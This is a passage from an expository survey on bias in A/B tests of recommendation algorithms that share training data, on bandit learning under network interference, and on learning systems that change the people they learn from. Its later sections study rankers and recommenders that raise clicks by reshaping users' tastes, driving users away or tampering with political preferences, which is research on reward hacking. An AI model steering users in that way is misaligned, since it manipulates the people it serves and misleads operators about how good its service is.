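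Shared training data can bias a platform's comparison of two ranking algorithms. The platform assigns users to the algorithms at random but usually trains both on everyone's data. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) gives the example of a new algorithm that puts more weight on watch time and so recommends more long videos. Long videos then make up more of the shared data, which changes the predictions that both algorithms use. In *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, Jeunen (2023) argues that tests with pooled data therefore cannot guarantee an unbiased comparison.

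Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. The test measures a new algorithm that has learned partly from the old one's data, a version nobody plans to launch. This violates the part of SUTVA that requires a single version of the treatment. In their simulations of 100 users and 1,000 items, ordinary tests exaggerated how often users took up recommendations by nearly a factor of ten in the worst cases.

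### Two experiments on live platforms

Brennan and colleagues also analysed an experiment on a large recommender with millions of users. The platform randomised whole countries, and in a quarter of the experiment its algorithm boosted recently published content. The algorithm in the control countries stayed the same, but people there watched more new content than before if their country's viewing overlapped heavily with that of treated countries. The shared model had probably learned from treated users' responses which new videos people enjoy.

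This is a before-and-after correlation across countries, and the researchers do not consider it fully rigorous. A trend shared by countries with similar tastes could also explain it, but that trend should have appeared in the treated countries too, where the correlation with overlap was close to zero.

An experiment at Meta provides a second kind of evidence. Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*, tested a ranker that gave a bonus to topics a user had rarely seen. For three weeks, one model learned from both the test and control groups. The test group played up to about 0.5 percent more short videos, but its lead then shrank. For the next two weeks, each group had a separate model that learned only from its own data, and the lead grew again. Novelty might explain the early rise and fall but not the recovery.

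### How a test can pick the wrong algorithm

A platform can tolerate some error in the estimated size of an effect if the test still identifies the better algorithm. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, work out when a test does so. In their model, two users arrive in each of T rounds, and the two algorithms are randomly assigned to them. Both algorithms choose an arm using the pooled history. The full-rollout effect is defined as a difference in expected regret, whereas the test compares the algorithms' regret while they share data.

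Suppose 80 percent of viewers finish video A and 20 percent finish video B. A *greedy* algorithm tries each video once, then always shows the one with the best average so far. There is a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance that A's first viewer gives up and B's first viewer finishes. A's average is then 0 and B's is 1. B's average will fall towards 0.2 but can never reach 0, so the algorithm never shows A again. This loses an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 finished videos per later viewer. The expected regret is therefore at least about 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 finished videos per viewer, or 24,000 per million viewers, and grows linearly with the number of viewers, T.

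Another algorithm usually shows the video with the best average but, after n results, picks one at random with probability proportional to 1/n. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T grows like log T, so does the algorithm's regret over T viewers, provided its exploration rate starts high enough. Going from a thousand viewers to a million roughly doubles its regret, while the greedy algorithm's regret grows a thousandfold.

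Suppose the greedy and exploring algorithms run side by side with pooled data and have the same unlucky start. After 20 showings, B has 6 finishes, an average of 0.3. The exploring algorithm then happens to show A, and the viewer finishes it. A's average rises from 0 to 0.5, so the greedy algorithm switches to A. The exploring algorithm still shows B occasionally and loses 0.6 finishes on average each time, while the greedy algorithm benefits from the data without that loss.

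Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's expected regret now stays below a constant, however long the test runs, while the exploring algorithm's still grows at least as fast as log T. The greedy algorithm therefore looks better in the test by a margin of order log T, although launching it to everyone would be worse by an amount of order T. A longer test doesn't help, because it increases the expected margin in favour of the worse algorithm.

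The partner does not have to explore much. It explores enough if, with high probability, it shows the best arm at least (4/Δ²) log T times, where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best. In the example, Δ is 0.6, so over 10,000 rounds it is enough to show A about 102 times, or in 1 percent of the partner's turns.

The result is different when the worse algorithm explores too much. Suppose that on its own it has regret of order √T, which is 100 for 10,000 rounds, while a better-tuned rival has regret of order log T, about 9. Pooling the data does not close this gap, because most of the first algorithm's loss comes from exploration that it does whatever the data show, so the test still picks the better algorithm. Li and colleagues prove this for two standard families of exploring algorithms. A platform should therefore worry most about candidates that explore too little. If a team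 removes exploration from its ranker to avoid poor recommendations, the test may well favor the change.

The model assumes that everyone has the same tastes. If a platform trained a separate model for each user, no data would pass between users and the bias would disappear. Most real rankers fall between these two cases, so the theorem shows that the bias can occur but not how often it does.

### The ramp-up diagnostic

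Platforms usually launch a new algorithm in stages, raising its share of users each time. Li and colleagues propose using these stages to check the test that favored the new algorithm. Moving users from a worse algorithm to a better one should raise the average outcome across all users. If the average falls instead, the test result may have the wrong sign, and the new algorithm was probably relying on data from the one it is replacing.

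In the two-video example, the exploring algorithm running alone gets close to 0.8 finished videos per viewer in a long run, while the greedy algorithm running alone averages at most about 0.776. The overall average must therefore fall at some point as the greedy share rises from 0 to 100 percent, even though the greedy group does better in an even split. When both algorithms explore enough, the researchers prove that total regret rises with the worse algorithm's share, so the check raises no false alarm in expectation.

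Performance may not fall until the greedy algorithm has nearly all the traffic. In a simulation with the same two success rates and 200 users, total regret jumped only when that share reached about 96 percent. A team that stopped at 90 percent to compare results would have missed the jump. On a large platform, the jump probably comes even closer to 100 percent, because a tiny share of users can supply the exploration the greedy algorithm needs.

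The simulation also starts each stage with an empty history. A real platform keeps its data, so a greedy ranker could do well using data from earlier exploration until enough new videos arrived. An alarm is worth investigating, but not getting one is only weak evidence that the test was right.

### A bias towards the incumbent

A test can instead underestimate a new algorithm that explores well. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) defines *algorithm adaptation bias* as the effect measured in a test minus the effect of a full launch. If only a small share of users get the new algorithm, most of its training data come from the old one. Creators also have little reason to adapt to a ranking rule that affects few of their viewers. The test then tends to favour the old algorithm.

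The two researchers, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, report two kinds of case. A new thumbnail format showed no significant effect in tests before each phase of its launch, but showed a gain in analyses after launch. Changes to ranking objectives showed small gains in tests and consistently larger ones afterwards. The researchers don't give the size of the gains in either case. Creators also updated their thumbnails after the first release, so the thumbnail gain may have little to do with training data.

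The bias can also favour the newcomer. When a greedy newcomer is tested on few users, almost all the exploration it learns from is done by the incumbent, so the test makes it look better than it is. Brennan and colleagues found that, for this reason, the bias shrank as the treated share grew in many of their simulations. To guess the direction of the bias, a platform needs to know which algorithm explores more.

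The spillover can also be small. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes tests at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, of a system that helps new content reach an audience. In theory, content that the test group discovers could spread to the control group and hide part of the gain. The engineers observed little of this, especially when the experiment included few users, though they give no figure.

### What isolation costs

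The most thorough way to separate two algorithms is to split both the users and the content, so that treated users see only treated items. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) reports a live test of this kind, designed to measure whether a new system made more items recommendable. Splitting users alone could not have measured this.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured what this does to the platform. They ran the same algorithm in every group at Snap and changed only how much content each group could see, so all the differences came from the design of the experiment. The losses below are for posts that the platform was still trying out. They are measured against a group of 10 percent of viewers, who could see posts from 70 percent of creators.

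| Group | View time | Stories watched to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of viewers, 10% of creators | −12.3% | −19.0% |
| 2% of viewers, 2% of creators | −29.8% | −41.8% |

Effects on the whole feed were about ten times smaller because people switched to established content, but such experiments usually study new posts. In a real test, both groups would lose about equally, so most of the loss would cancel out when the groups are compared. The platform would still be testing its new algorithm in a worse environment than the one it would launch into.

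To plan later tests, Shen and colleagues fit the formula 1 − p^(1/α) to the loss, where p is the share of creators that a group keeps and α is a constant for each measure. For view time, α is 14.9, so limiting the loss to 5 percent requires each group to have about 47 percent of creators and viewers (0.95^14.9). Two groups of that size take up nearly the whole platform, so only one such test can run at a time. For completed stories, α is 9.2 and each group would need 62 percent, which is impossible with two groups. These numbers are rough, and the formula underestimated the losses in the 2 percent group by 8 to 10 percentage points.

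### Separate data, weights and filters

A platform can leave the content alone and split only the training data, as Meta did in its second phase. Meta could do this because it has over a billion users, so each of two equal groups was large enough to train a good model. Li and colleagues point out that the platform must also keep separate counts of likes and store separate neural networks for every test it runs in parallel. Zheng and Zhao think this may be too expensive at scale.

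Switchback experiments have this problem too, because data from one period train the model used in the next. Luo and colleagues explain the lasting effect of the sleep reminders this way.

*Weighted training* fits each algorithm's model to all the data but weights each record by how likely it was to come from that algorithm's group. Suppose half the users get the new algorithm, and long videos make up 60 percent of what it shows and 40 percent of what the old one shows. A record of a long video then has a 0.6 chance of coming from the new algorithm, so it gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 in the new algorithm's model and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in the old one's. For the new model, weighting raises the share of long videos from 50 percent of the pooled data to 60 percent, as it would be after a full launch.

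Si compared the methods in 100 simulated tests, each with 1.28 million users split equally. The table shows the errors in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points. The last column comes from tests of two identical algorithms, where a sound method should give a false positive about 5 percent of the time.

| Training during the test | Average error | Spread (standard deviation) | False alarms |
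|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | +1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| No retraining | +1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted data | +0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Training each group's model only on that group's data nearly removes the average error, but it makes a single test unreliable. Everyone in a group gets recommendations from the same model, so the effects of a quirk in that model do not average out over users. The usual standard error does not account for this and is about 15 times too small. When only a fifth of users got the new algorithm, however, separate data had an average error of −1.9 points, no better than pooling. Weighting had a much smaller error, but it still gave too many false alarms and needs two ranking models plus a third to estimate the weights. Brennan and colleagues doubt that platforms can easily estimate the probabilities needed for the weights.

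A simpler compromise is to discard the records on which the two models disagree most. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at Dable, a company that bids for advertising space. The paper uses a simulation to measure how far each model's choices departed from those of a model that had never shared data. The distance was 6.61 with pooled data, 0.80 with separate data, and 0.51 when the new model used its own data plus the 22 percent of the old model's records on which both would have picked the same ad.

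They then ran a live test for one advertiser. The cost per click in local currency was 19.58 with the reference model, 9.73 with pooled data, 10.74 with separate data and 20.02 with a filter based on bid prices. The filter came closest to the reference, but this is weak evidence because the comparison lasted only three days and the confidence interval for the reference alone runs from 13.33 to 32.16. The filter had also done no better than pooling in the simulation, so the two experiments give conflicting evidence about which records to drop. To build the reference, the company had to give the new model all of this advertiser's traffic on the site for two days, which a platform still deciding whether to launch may not want to do.

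## Learning whom to treat when people affect each other

A health programme has to choose whom to call this week, see what happens, and choose again next week. If people affect each other, spillovers change both how much good a call does and what the programme can learn from it. Most work on bandits with interference dates from 2024 or later and consists of theorems and simulations.

### A six-person example

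There are n people and T rounds. In each round t the learner picks a treatment vector **z**ₜ of zeros and ones, with at most B ones because its budget covers B treatments. It then observes a noisy outcome for every person, treated or not. The aim is to

maximise Σₜ Σᵢ Yᵢ(**z**ₜ), with Σᵢ zₜᵢ ≤ B in every round.

Regret is the shortfall in reward compared with always using the best feasible vector. Some of the papers below sum it over people instead of averaging it as in the earlier definition, which makes it n times larger.

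Suppose six people form a star, in which a hub is friends with the other five and there are no other friendships. The learner can treat one person per round. Treating the hub raises the hub's outcome by 1, treating anyone else raises that person's outcome by 2, and each friend of the treated person gains 0.5. The total gain is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 from treating the hub and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 from treating one of the others.

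A learner that counts only the treated person's outcome compares 1 for the hub with 2 for the alternative, so it never settles on the hub. It loses 3.5 − 2.5 = 1 in every round, so its regret grows linearly with T. More data won't help, because its estimates of 1 and 2 are both correct.

### Why the total is not enough

Judging each choice by the total outcome of the whole population solves this problem in a group of six but is slow in a large population. Suppose the star belongs to a population of 1,000, and each person's outcome varies independently between rounds with a standard deviation of 1. The total then has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32, so a difference of 1 is hard to detect. The total for the six people in the star has a standard deviation of only about 2.4. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the variance, so a learner that uses the population total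 needs about 167 times as many rounds (1,000/6) as one that uses the star's total.

Wang, Bastani and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this in *Learning to target with network interference*. They assume that effects add up and that at most s people's treatments affect any one person's outcome, though one person may influence any number of others. There is no budget limit, so it is best to treat a person whenever the total effect of treating them, summed over everybody, is positive. Their algorithms for a known or partly known network randomise each person's treatment, in batches that double in length, until the data show the sign of that total, and then fix it. The table gives the worst-case order of total regret across all n people, omitting logarithmic factors.

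| What the learner has to go on | Regret over T rounds |
|---|---|
| Only the total outcome | at least n^(3/2) √T (if T ≥ n) |
| Individual outcomes and the full network | n √(sT) |
| Individual outcomes and how many people each person affects | n s √T |
| Individual outcomes and the value of s | n (sT)^(2/3) |

With 10,000 people and s = 10, the top two rows differ by a factor of √(10,000/10), or about 32. The researchers also ran the methods on the social networks of 74 Indian villages with simulated treatment effects. The learner that used only the total lost the most, and the two methods with network information lost the least. Knowing only how many people each person affects may therefore be enough in practice. This is useful because people may tell a survey how many friends they have without naming them.

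### One treatment for everybody

An operator that knows where people are can use distance in place of a network. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference* (Jia, Frazier and Kallus, 2024) assumes that spillovers fade with distance, as they might between drivers for a ride-hailing firm. If two assignments give the same treatments to everyone within distance r of a person, that person's outcomes under the two differ by at most ψ(r), which shrinks as r grows. Rewards may otherwise change arbitrarily from round to round, so the method doesn't require a stable market.

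To get this generality, Jia and colleagues measure regret against a weak benchmark, the best single action for everybody. In the star, suppose the learner may treat any number of people at a cost of 3 each. Treating all six yields 3.5 + 5 × 2.5 = 16 and costs 18, a net loss of 2, so the best uniform policy is to treat nobody. A learner that never treats anyone therefore has zero regret by this standard, even though treating only the hub would gain 0.5 per round.

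A switchback policy gives everyone the same action in each round. Its expected regret over T rounds with k actions is of order √(kT). Jia and colleagues prove that no policy can improve on this order in the worst case, however many units there are. But because a switchback tries only one action per round, bad luck can make its actual regret much larger than expected.

Their alternative divides the map into clusters and draws an action for each one separately. It estimates what an action would do for everyone from the units whose whole surroundings received it. This is hard for actions the learner now rarely uses. If each square on a fixed grid gets an action with probability 0.1, a unit near a corner where four squares meet has only a 0.1⁴ chance, or 1 in 10,000, of being surrounded by it. To avoid this, the algorithm redraws the borders at random every round. Each unit then has a reasonable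 chance of lying well inside one cluster, so its chance of being surrounded by the action is proportional to 0.1 instead of 0.1⁴. Expected regret keeps the same order, and the risk of a much larger loss shrinks as the number of units grows.

### Treatments that interact

Agarwal and colleagues compare the learner with the best joint action, which can treat every unit differently. They assume that each unit's outcome depends on the treatments of at most s units, including itself, but it can depend on those treatments in any way. For example, treating a second friend of a unit may add nothing, or may cancel the benefit of treating the first.

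To estimate such effects they use Fourier analysis, which here means writing the outcome as a sum with one term for each subset of the neighbourhood. With treatment coded as +1 and no treatment as −1, the outcome of a person with one friend is

r(a₁, a₂) = θ₀ + θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + θ₁₂a₁a₂.

These four coefficients can describe any dependence on two treatments, and 2ˢ coefficients can describe any dependence on s treatments. The learner assigns treatments at random for a while and estimates each unit's coefficients by regression. It then uses the joint action with the highest predicted average for all remaining rounds. Its regret per unit is of order (kˢT)^(2/3) if it is given the network. Otherwise, it can use the Lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, and its regret rises by a factor of about n^(1/3).

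The exponent s limits the method to small neighbourhoods. A person with 20 friends has 2²¹ coefficients, about two million. When the network is unknown, the regression starts with all 2ⁿ possible terms, which for 100 people is about 10³⁰. Agarwal and colleagues suggest leaving out terms that involve many people, but their simulations use around a dozen units or fewer.

### Learning the network at the same time

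Gleich, Laber and Volfovsky (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Learning Under Unknown Network Interference*, extend Thompson sampling to a network that the learner can't see. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over both the links and the sizes of the effects. It draws from this distribution by Gibbs sampling, which means redrawing one part at a time while holding the rest fixed. Each round has four steps:

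1. Take the current guess of the network as given and draw effect sizes that fit the past outcomes.
2. Take those effect sizes as given, go through every pair of people, and redraw whether they are linked. The odds depend on how much better a link would have predicted the pair's past outcomes.
3. Repeat the first two steps, ten times in all.
4. Treat the B people who would produce the highest total if the drawn network and effects were correct, then record everyone's outcomes.

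In the star, suppose the learner's prior probability of a link between the hub and another person is 10 percent. A friend's treatment is known to add 0.5 to a person's outcome, and the noise has variance 1. If the link exists, each round in which the learner treats only the hub adds an average of 0.5²/2 = 0.125 to the log odds of the link. The log odds start at log(1/9) = −2.2, so it takes about 18 such rounds to reach even odds and about 35 to reach 90 percent.

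The learner doesn't always need to know every link. If spillovers are additive, meaning that each treated friend adds the same amount whoever else is treated, the total outcome is a constant plus one score for each treated person. A person's score is their own gain from treatment plus the total effect on others. In the star, the hub scores 3.5 and everyone else scores 2.5. The best choice is to treat the B people with the highest scores, so the learner has to learn n scores instead of up to n(n − 1)/2 links.

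For this additive case, Gleich and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most

R √( nTB log(en/B) / 2 ),

where R is the largest possible loss in one round and e ≈ 2.718. The factor B log(en/B) comes from the number of groups of B people that the learner has to choose between. For 63 people, 13 treatments per round and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 3,250R. A learner that made the worst possible choice every time would lose 10,000R, so the guarantee is real but loose. It is also an average over networks and effects drawn from the learner's prior, not a promise about every network. And it covers exact sampling from the distribution, whereas the Gibbs steps only approximate it. Whether the practical algorithm has the same guarantee is an open question.

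Gleich and colleagues prove that, without the additive assumption, any learner that does well on every network must have regret of order at least n log T, because it has to find the network. Their proof uses people who may be linked in pairs. The learner treats one person per round, and the treatment benefits only that person's partner, if they have one. Halving the size of the spillover doubles the minimum regret, since a link half as strong takes four times as many trials to detect and each trial adds half as much regret.

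The paper's best upper bound for the general case is much higher, with a loss from discovery of order n² log T. It comes from a method that treats each person alone until every link is clear. With 63 people, a spillover of 0.5, a noise variance of 1 and a planned 10,000 rounds, the method needs 560 rounds per person under the paper's formula. The total is 35,280 rounds, more than three times the number planned.

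### Tests on a village and a school

The researchers tested the Gibbs method on two real networks with simulated outcomes. One links 63 households that borrow money from each other in an Indian village. The other links 121 students at one of the schools in the anti-conflict experiment that Aronow and Samii analysed. Each simulated person gained from being treated and from having a larger share of their friends treated, and the learner could treat about a fifth of the population in each of 10,000 rounds.

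The method's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds on both networks. The regret of a version that ignored spillovers grew in proportion to the number of rounds, like that of the learner in the star. Compared with a learner that knew the true links, the method still had about 4.5 times as much regret in the village and 3.8 times as much in the school.

The recovered village network had a median F1 score of 0.74. F1 combines the share of claimed links that are real with the share of real links found, and 1 is perfect. Even so, the estimated full-rollout effect was typically within about 0.13 of its true value of 1.00.

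The simulated spillovers in these tests were additive, as the learner assumed, which gave the method an important advantage. In a smaller test with eight people, the treatments of two friends could interact, so the spillovers were not always additive. The table gives median regret after 2,000 rounds in this test.

| Method | Weak interactions | Strong interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs, allowing for interactions | 141 | 134 |
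| Gibbs, assuming additive spillovers | 101 | 4,358 |
| Testing each person alone first | 1,276 | 1,833 |
| Agarwal and colleagues' method | 1,571 | 2,435 |

The additive version did best when interactions were weak, because it had 36 coefficients to learn instead of 204, but it did worse than every other method when they were strong. If an operator doesn't know how treatments interact, assuming that they don't is a large risk for a small gain.

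The number of rounds these methods need is a more basic obstacle for public programmes. A programme that decides once a week would take 192 years to complete 10,000 rounds. A video platform could complete them quickly, but the methods also assume that one round's effects end before the next begins, which is less likely when rounds are short.

### Learning from one past experiment

A programme with few rounds can instead learn a rule from a single experiment and then apply it. *Policy Targeting under Network Interference* (Viviano, 2024) shows how to do this without mapping the population's network. Researchers sample some people, randomise treatment among them and their friends, and record the outcomes of those sampled. They then look for a rule for choosing whom to treat based on characteristics such as age or income. The main assumption is that spillovers depend on how many of a person's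 friends are treated, not on which ones.

To evaluate a candidate rule, the researchers find sampled people whose treatment and number of treated friends happened to match what the rule would have produced. They weight each person's outcome by one over the probability of that match, as Aronow and Samii did for exposures. They compute this weighted average for every rule they are willing to consider and choose the rule with the highest. Regret here means the gap in average outcome between the best of those rules and the chosen one. If nobody has more than a fixed number of friends, regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the sample halves it.

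Estimating how well a treatment rule works is harder when people have many friends. In an experiment that treats people by coin toss, someone with ten friends has a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten are treated. The data will therefore contain few matches for a rule that treats everybody in a close-knit group, and the estimate for that rule will be noisy.

Viviano applied the method to data from an experiment that gave farmers information about insurance. Estimated take-up was up to 30 percentage points higher than under rules that ignored network effects, although the method chose whom to inform without network data. The comparison used data held back from the fitting, but nobody deployed the rules on new farmers.

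The units an operator treats can also be entirely different from the people who benefit. In *Towards Optimal Environmental Policies*, Kim, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues (2024) study which American coal-fired power plants should get scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur dioxide from their emissions. They add up each plant's effect on every community its pollution reaches, then divide by the cost of the scrubber. This is the same idea as the hub's score of 3.5, but it also accounts for cost. They estimate that the best choice of plants would prevent between 13,353 and 31,906 hospitalisations for ischaemic heart disease a year, depending on the budget. Unlike Viviano's, these estimates come from observational data, so they depend on having measured everything that influenced both which plants had scrubbers and how healthy the nearby communities were. The researchers also treat the map of how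 pollution travels as known.

### When a forbidden policy looks allowed

Sometimes a government wants to reach a target while spending as little as possible. In *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference*, Dal Torrione, Park and Forastiere (2026) look for the policy that treats the fewest people while keeping the average outcome at or above a required level. They assume partial interference, which means that people can affect others in their own group, such as a household, but not people in other groups.

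Their policies assign each person a probability of treatment. Randomising can help when people in a household look the same in the data. Suppose two such siblings do well only if exactly one of them gets a cash transfer. A fixed rule based on their characteristics must treat both or neither, so it always fails, but tossing a separate coin for each sibling succeeds half the time.

The researchers estimate a policy's outcome by reweighting households from an earlier experiment. Suppose the experiment used a coin toss to decide whether to treat each child. In a household with three children, the probability that all three were treated was 1/8, or 0.125. Under a policy that treats each child independently with probability 0.8, that probability is 0.8³ = 0.512. A household where all three were treated gets a weight of 0.512/0.125 ≈ 4.1. In large households the weights can become extreme, which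 makes the estimates noisy.

Noisy estimates can make a search for the cheapest policy that meets a target choose one that misses it. Suppose the target is 80 percent school attendance, and 20 cheap policies would each achieve 79 percent. If each estimate has a standard error of one point, each policy has a 16 percent chance of appearing to meet the target. If the errors are independent, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will, and the search will then pick a policy that falls short. Estimates for real policies share data, so their errors are correlated and the probability is lower, but the search still favours policies that looked good by luck.

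The remedy is a safety margin, such as requiring the estimate to reach 82 percent. Each of the 20 policies then passes only if its estimate is at least three standard errors too high, and the chance that any passes falls to about 3 percent. However, the programme may treat more people than necessary. Dal Torrione and colleagues replace the hard cut-off with a penalty that falls gradually to zero across the margin. Their measure of regret counts both extra treatment and any failure to meet the target. With N households, regret shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4), or √(log N / N) if some policy can beat the target comfortably. Going from 1,000 to 16,000 households halves regret at the slower rate and cuts it by about 70 percent at the faster one. The researchers also propose a larger margin for policies with noisier estimates.

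They applied this to a Colombian experiment that paid families when their children attended school. Earlier research had found that the payments lowered attendance among untreated siblings, especially sisters. Policies that accounted for these spillovers and let the probability of treatment vary between children could reach an attendance target with fewer transfers. Most of the chosen policies met the target when tested on households left out of the fitting, but the rest narrowly missed it, so a margin chosen from the data reduces the risk of breaking the constraint without removing it.

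### Effects on people who come later

A treatment can also affect people who haven't arrived yet. Xiang, Wang and Cai (2025), in *Foresighted Online Policy Optimization with Interference*, study people who arrive one at a time, such as hotel guests who each get a price. The outcome for guest t depends on the hotel's choice for that guest and on a weighted sum of its earlier choices, κₜ = Σ wₜₛaₛ over all s < t, multiplied by an effect size γ. The best rule is to choose action 1 whenever

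(immediate gain from action 1) + γ Σ wₛₜ ≥ 0, summing over all later guests s > t.

Suppose a hotel earns €5 more now by charging a guest the higher price, but its profit from each guest falls by €8 times the share of the previous ten guests who paid that price. Charging one guest the higher price then costs the hotel €0.80 on each of the next ten guests, or €8 in total. That is a net loss of €3, so the hotel should keep the price low.

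A learner can estimate γ perfectly and still choose the wrong price. Xiang and colleagues call a policy myopic if it accounts for how past actions affect the present guest but ignores how the present action will affect later ones. κₜ is already fixed when the next guest arrives, so it is the same for both prices and cancels out of the comparison. The myopic hotel therefore expects to gain €5 from each guest by raising the price, and always raises it, which leaves it €3 per guest worse off in the long run.

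Learning γ requires more than occasional random choices. If the relevant average covers the last 100 guests, one random price changes it by only one percentage point, which is too little to reveal much. So whenever the data contain too little variation, the algorithm also imposes the same action on a whole run of consecutive people. Operators must also supply the weights in advance, meaning how strongly and for how long each choice affects later people, and few would know them.

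The researchers prove that regret, under either of two definitions, grows more slowly than the number of people. One definition counts the losses that have appeared by time T, and the other also counts later losses caused by actions taken before T. The difference can be large in a short trial. If the hotel stops its experiment just after a price rise, it records the €5 gain and none of the €8 cost.

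## Policies that change the people they learn from

In the hotel example, a price affects the profit from later guests but does not change their tastes. A feed ranker can change tastes, because what people watch affects what they want to watch next. It can also change who uses the platform, since people who dislike their feeds tend to leave. Either change can raise the ranker's reward without improving the service for anyone.

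### Two ways to raise the click rate

Suppose a video platform has 1,000 football fans and 1,000 browsers, who like a bit of everything and so are hard to predict. Fans click on 60 percent of the football videos they see. Browsers click on 30 percent of the videos in a varied feed, but on only 10 percent of football videos. If the ranker shows football to the fans and a varied feed to the browsers, the average click rate is 45 percent.

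The ranker could get more clicks by changing what browsers want. Suppose 20 football videos in a row turn half of them into fans. Over 100 recommendations, a browser with a varied feed clicks 30 times. If the ranker starts with 20 football videos instead, each browser clicks on only 2 of them. The new fans then click on 48 of the remaining 80 videos, and the others, back on a varied feed, click on 24. The average is 2 + (48 + 24)/2 = 38 clicks, a gain of 8 per browser. Click data don't measure whether the new fans are better off.

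The ranker could also raise its click rate by losing users. If poor recommendations drive away half the browsers, the click rate among the remaining users is (1,000 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.3)/1,500 = 50 percent, even though nobody clicks more often than before. Total clicks per round fall from 900 to 750, so the ranker would gain if it were rewarded for its click rate but lose if it were rewarded for total clicks.

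A ranker that counts only the next click gains nothing by showing football to browsers, because each football video loses it 0.2 clicks. A reinforcement learner that also counts later clicks can gain from showing it. SAHELI has to count later effects too in order to value a phone call correctly, so limiting every learner to immediate rewards would solve the ranker's problem but make SAHELI value calls incorrectly.

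### Auto-induced distributional shift

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) names the general problem. A distributional shift is a change in the data that a system receives, and it is *auto-induced* if the system's own behaviour caused it. When roads ice over, a crash predictor trained in summer faces a shift that it did not cause. A feed can cause a shift in P(y | x), the probability that a given kind of person clicks, or in P(x), the mix of people who use the service.

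Krueger and colleagues show that short-sightedness can fail as a safeguard. In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. A learner trained only on the present reward should never cooperate, and a standard method produced this result. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores, so they were more likely to be copied, and large populations often ended up cooperating.

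Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the equivalent in a feed is giving up clicks today to change users. A company that tests several rankers for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks is also selecting for delayed effects, even if each ranker predicts only the next click.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article to one type of user always increased that type's interest in the topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but tastes and the user base also shifted faster. Typically only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so the result is evidence only that changing the training method can speed them up.

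### Performative prediction

Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a more general theory in 2020. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction*, a 2023 survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, gives two everyday examples. A platform that predicts someone will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A forecast that a road will be clear attracts drivers, and the added traffic helps to make the forecast wrong.

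Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Performative prediction replaces it with a *distribution map* D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying the model θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Suppose a platform predicts that a share ŷ of its users will click on football, and promotes football accordingly. Without promotion, 20 percent would click, and with it the share is 0.2 + 0.5ŷ. If the platform predicts 20 percent, 30 percent click. It retrains and predicts 30 percent, and 35 percent click. The next round gives 37.5 percent, and the process settles at 40 percent, where the prediction matches the outcome. This is a *performatively stable* point, because retraining on the new data no longer changes the model.

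Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the error function is well behaved and the model's effect on the data is weak enough. In the example, the distance to the stable point halves with each retraining because a one-point change in the prediction moves the outcome by half a point. If the same change moved the outcome by two points, the distance would double.

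At the stable point, the platform's forecast is perfectly accurate, yet football is twice as popular as it would be without promotion. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers because the data collected there are always consistent with the model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always possible, no matter how they influence the outcome, but often undesirable. Accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a ranker has not changed people's tastes.

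A stable point may not give the lowest error. At 40 percent, the average squared error is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. If the platform instead predicted that nobody would click, 20 percent still would, but the error would be only 0.20 because this wrong forecast makes people easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate *learning*, which means fitting present data better, from *steering*, which means moving people to where the error is lower. If φ is the model now in use, then

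PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ].

The first term measures the effect of learning, and the bracketed term measures the effect of steering users. Changing the prediction from 40 percent to zero raises the first term from 0.24 to 0.40, but steering subtracts 0.20. The total is therefore 0.20, and the whole improvement comes from changing the users.

### A recommender that learned to polarise

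In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) simulated a learning recommender that could gain from changing users' political preferences. By their definition, a recommender exploits *user tampering* if it makes some recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

Each simulated user gets 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user has a hidden probability of clicking on a post from each source. For the "strong left" user these probabilities start at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and for the centrist at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The recommender's only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked. Its reward is 1 per click. It trains on five users with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward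 of each action in each state.

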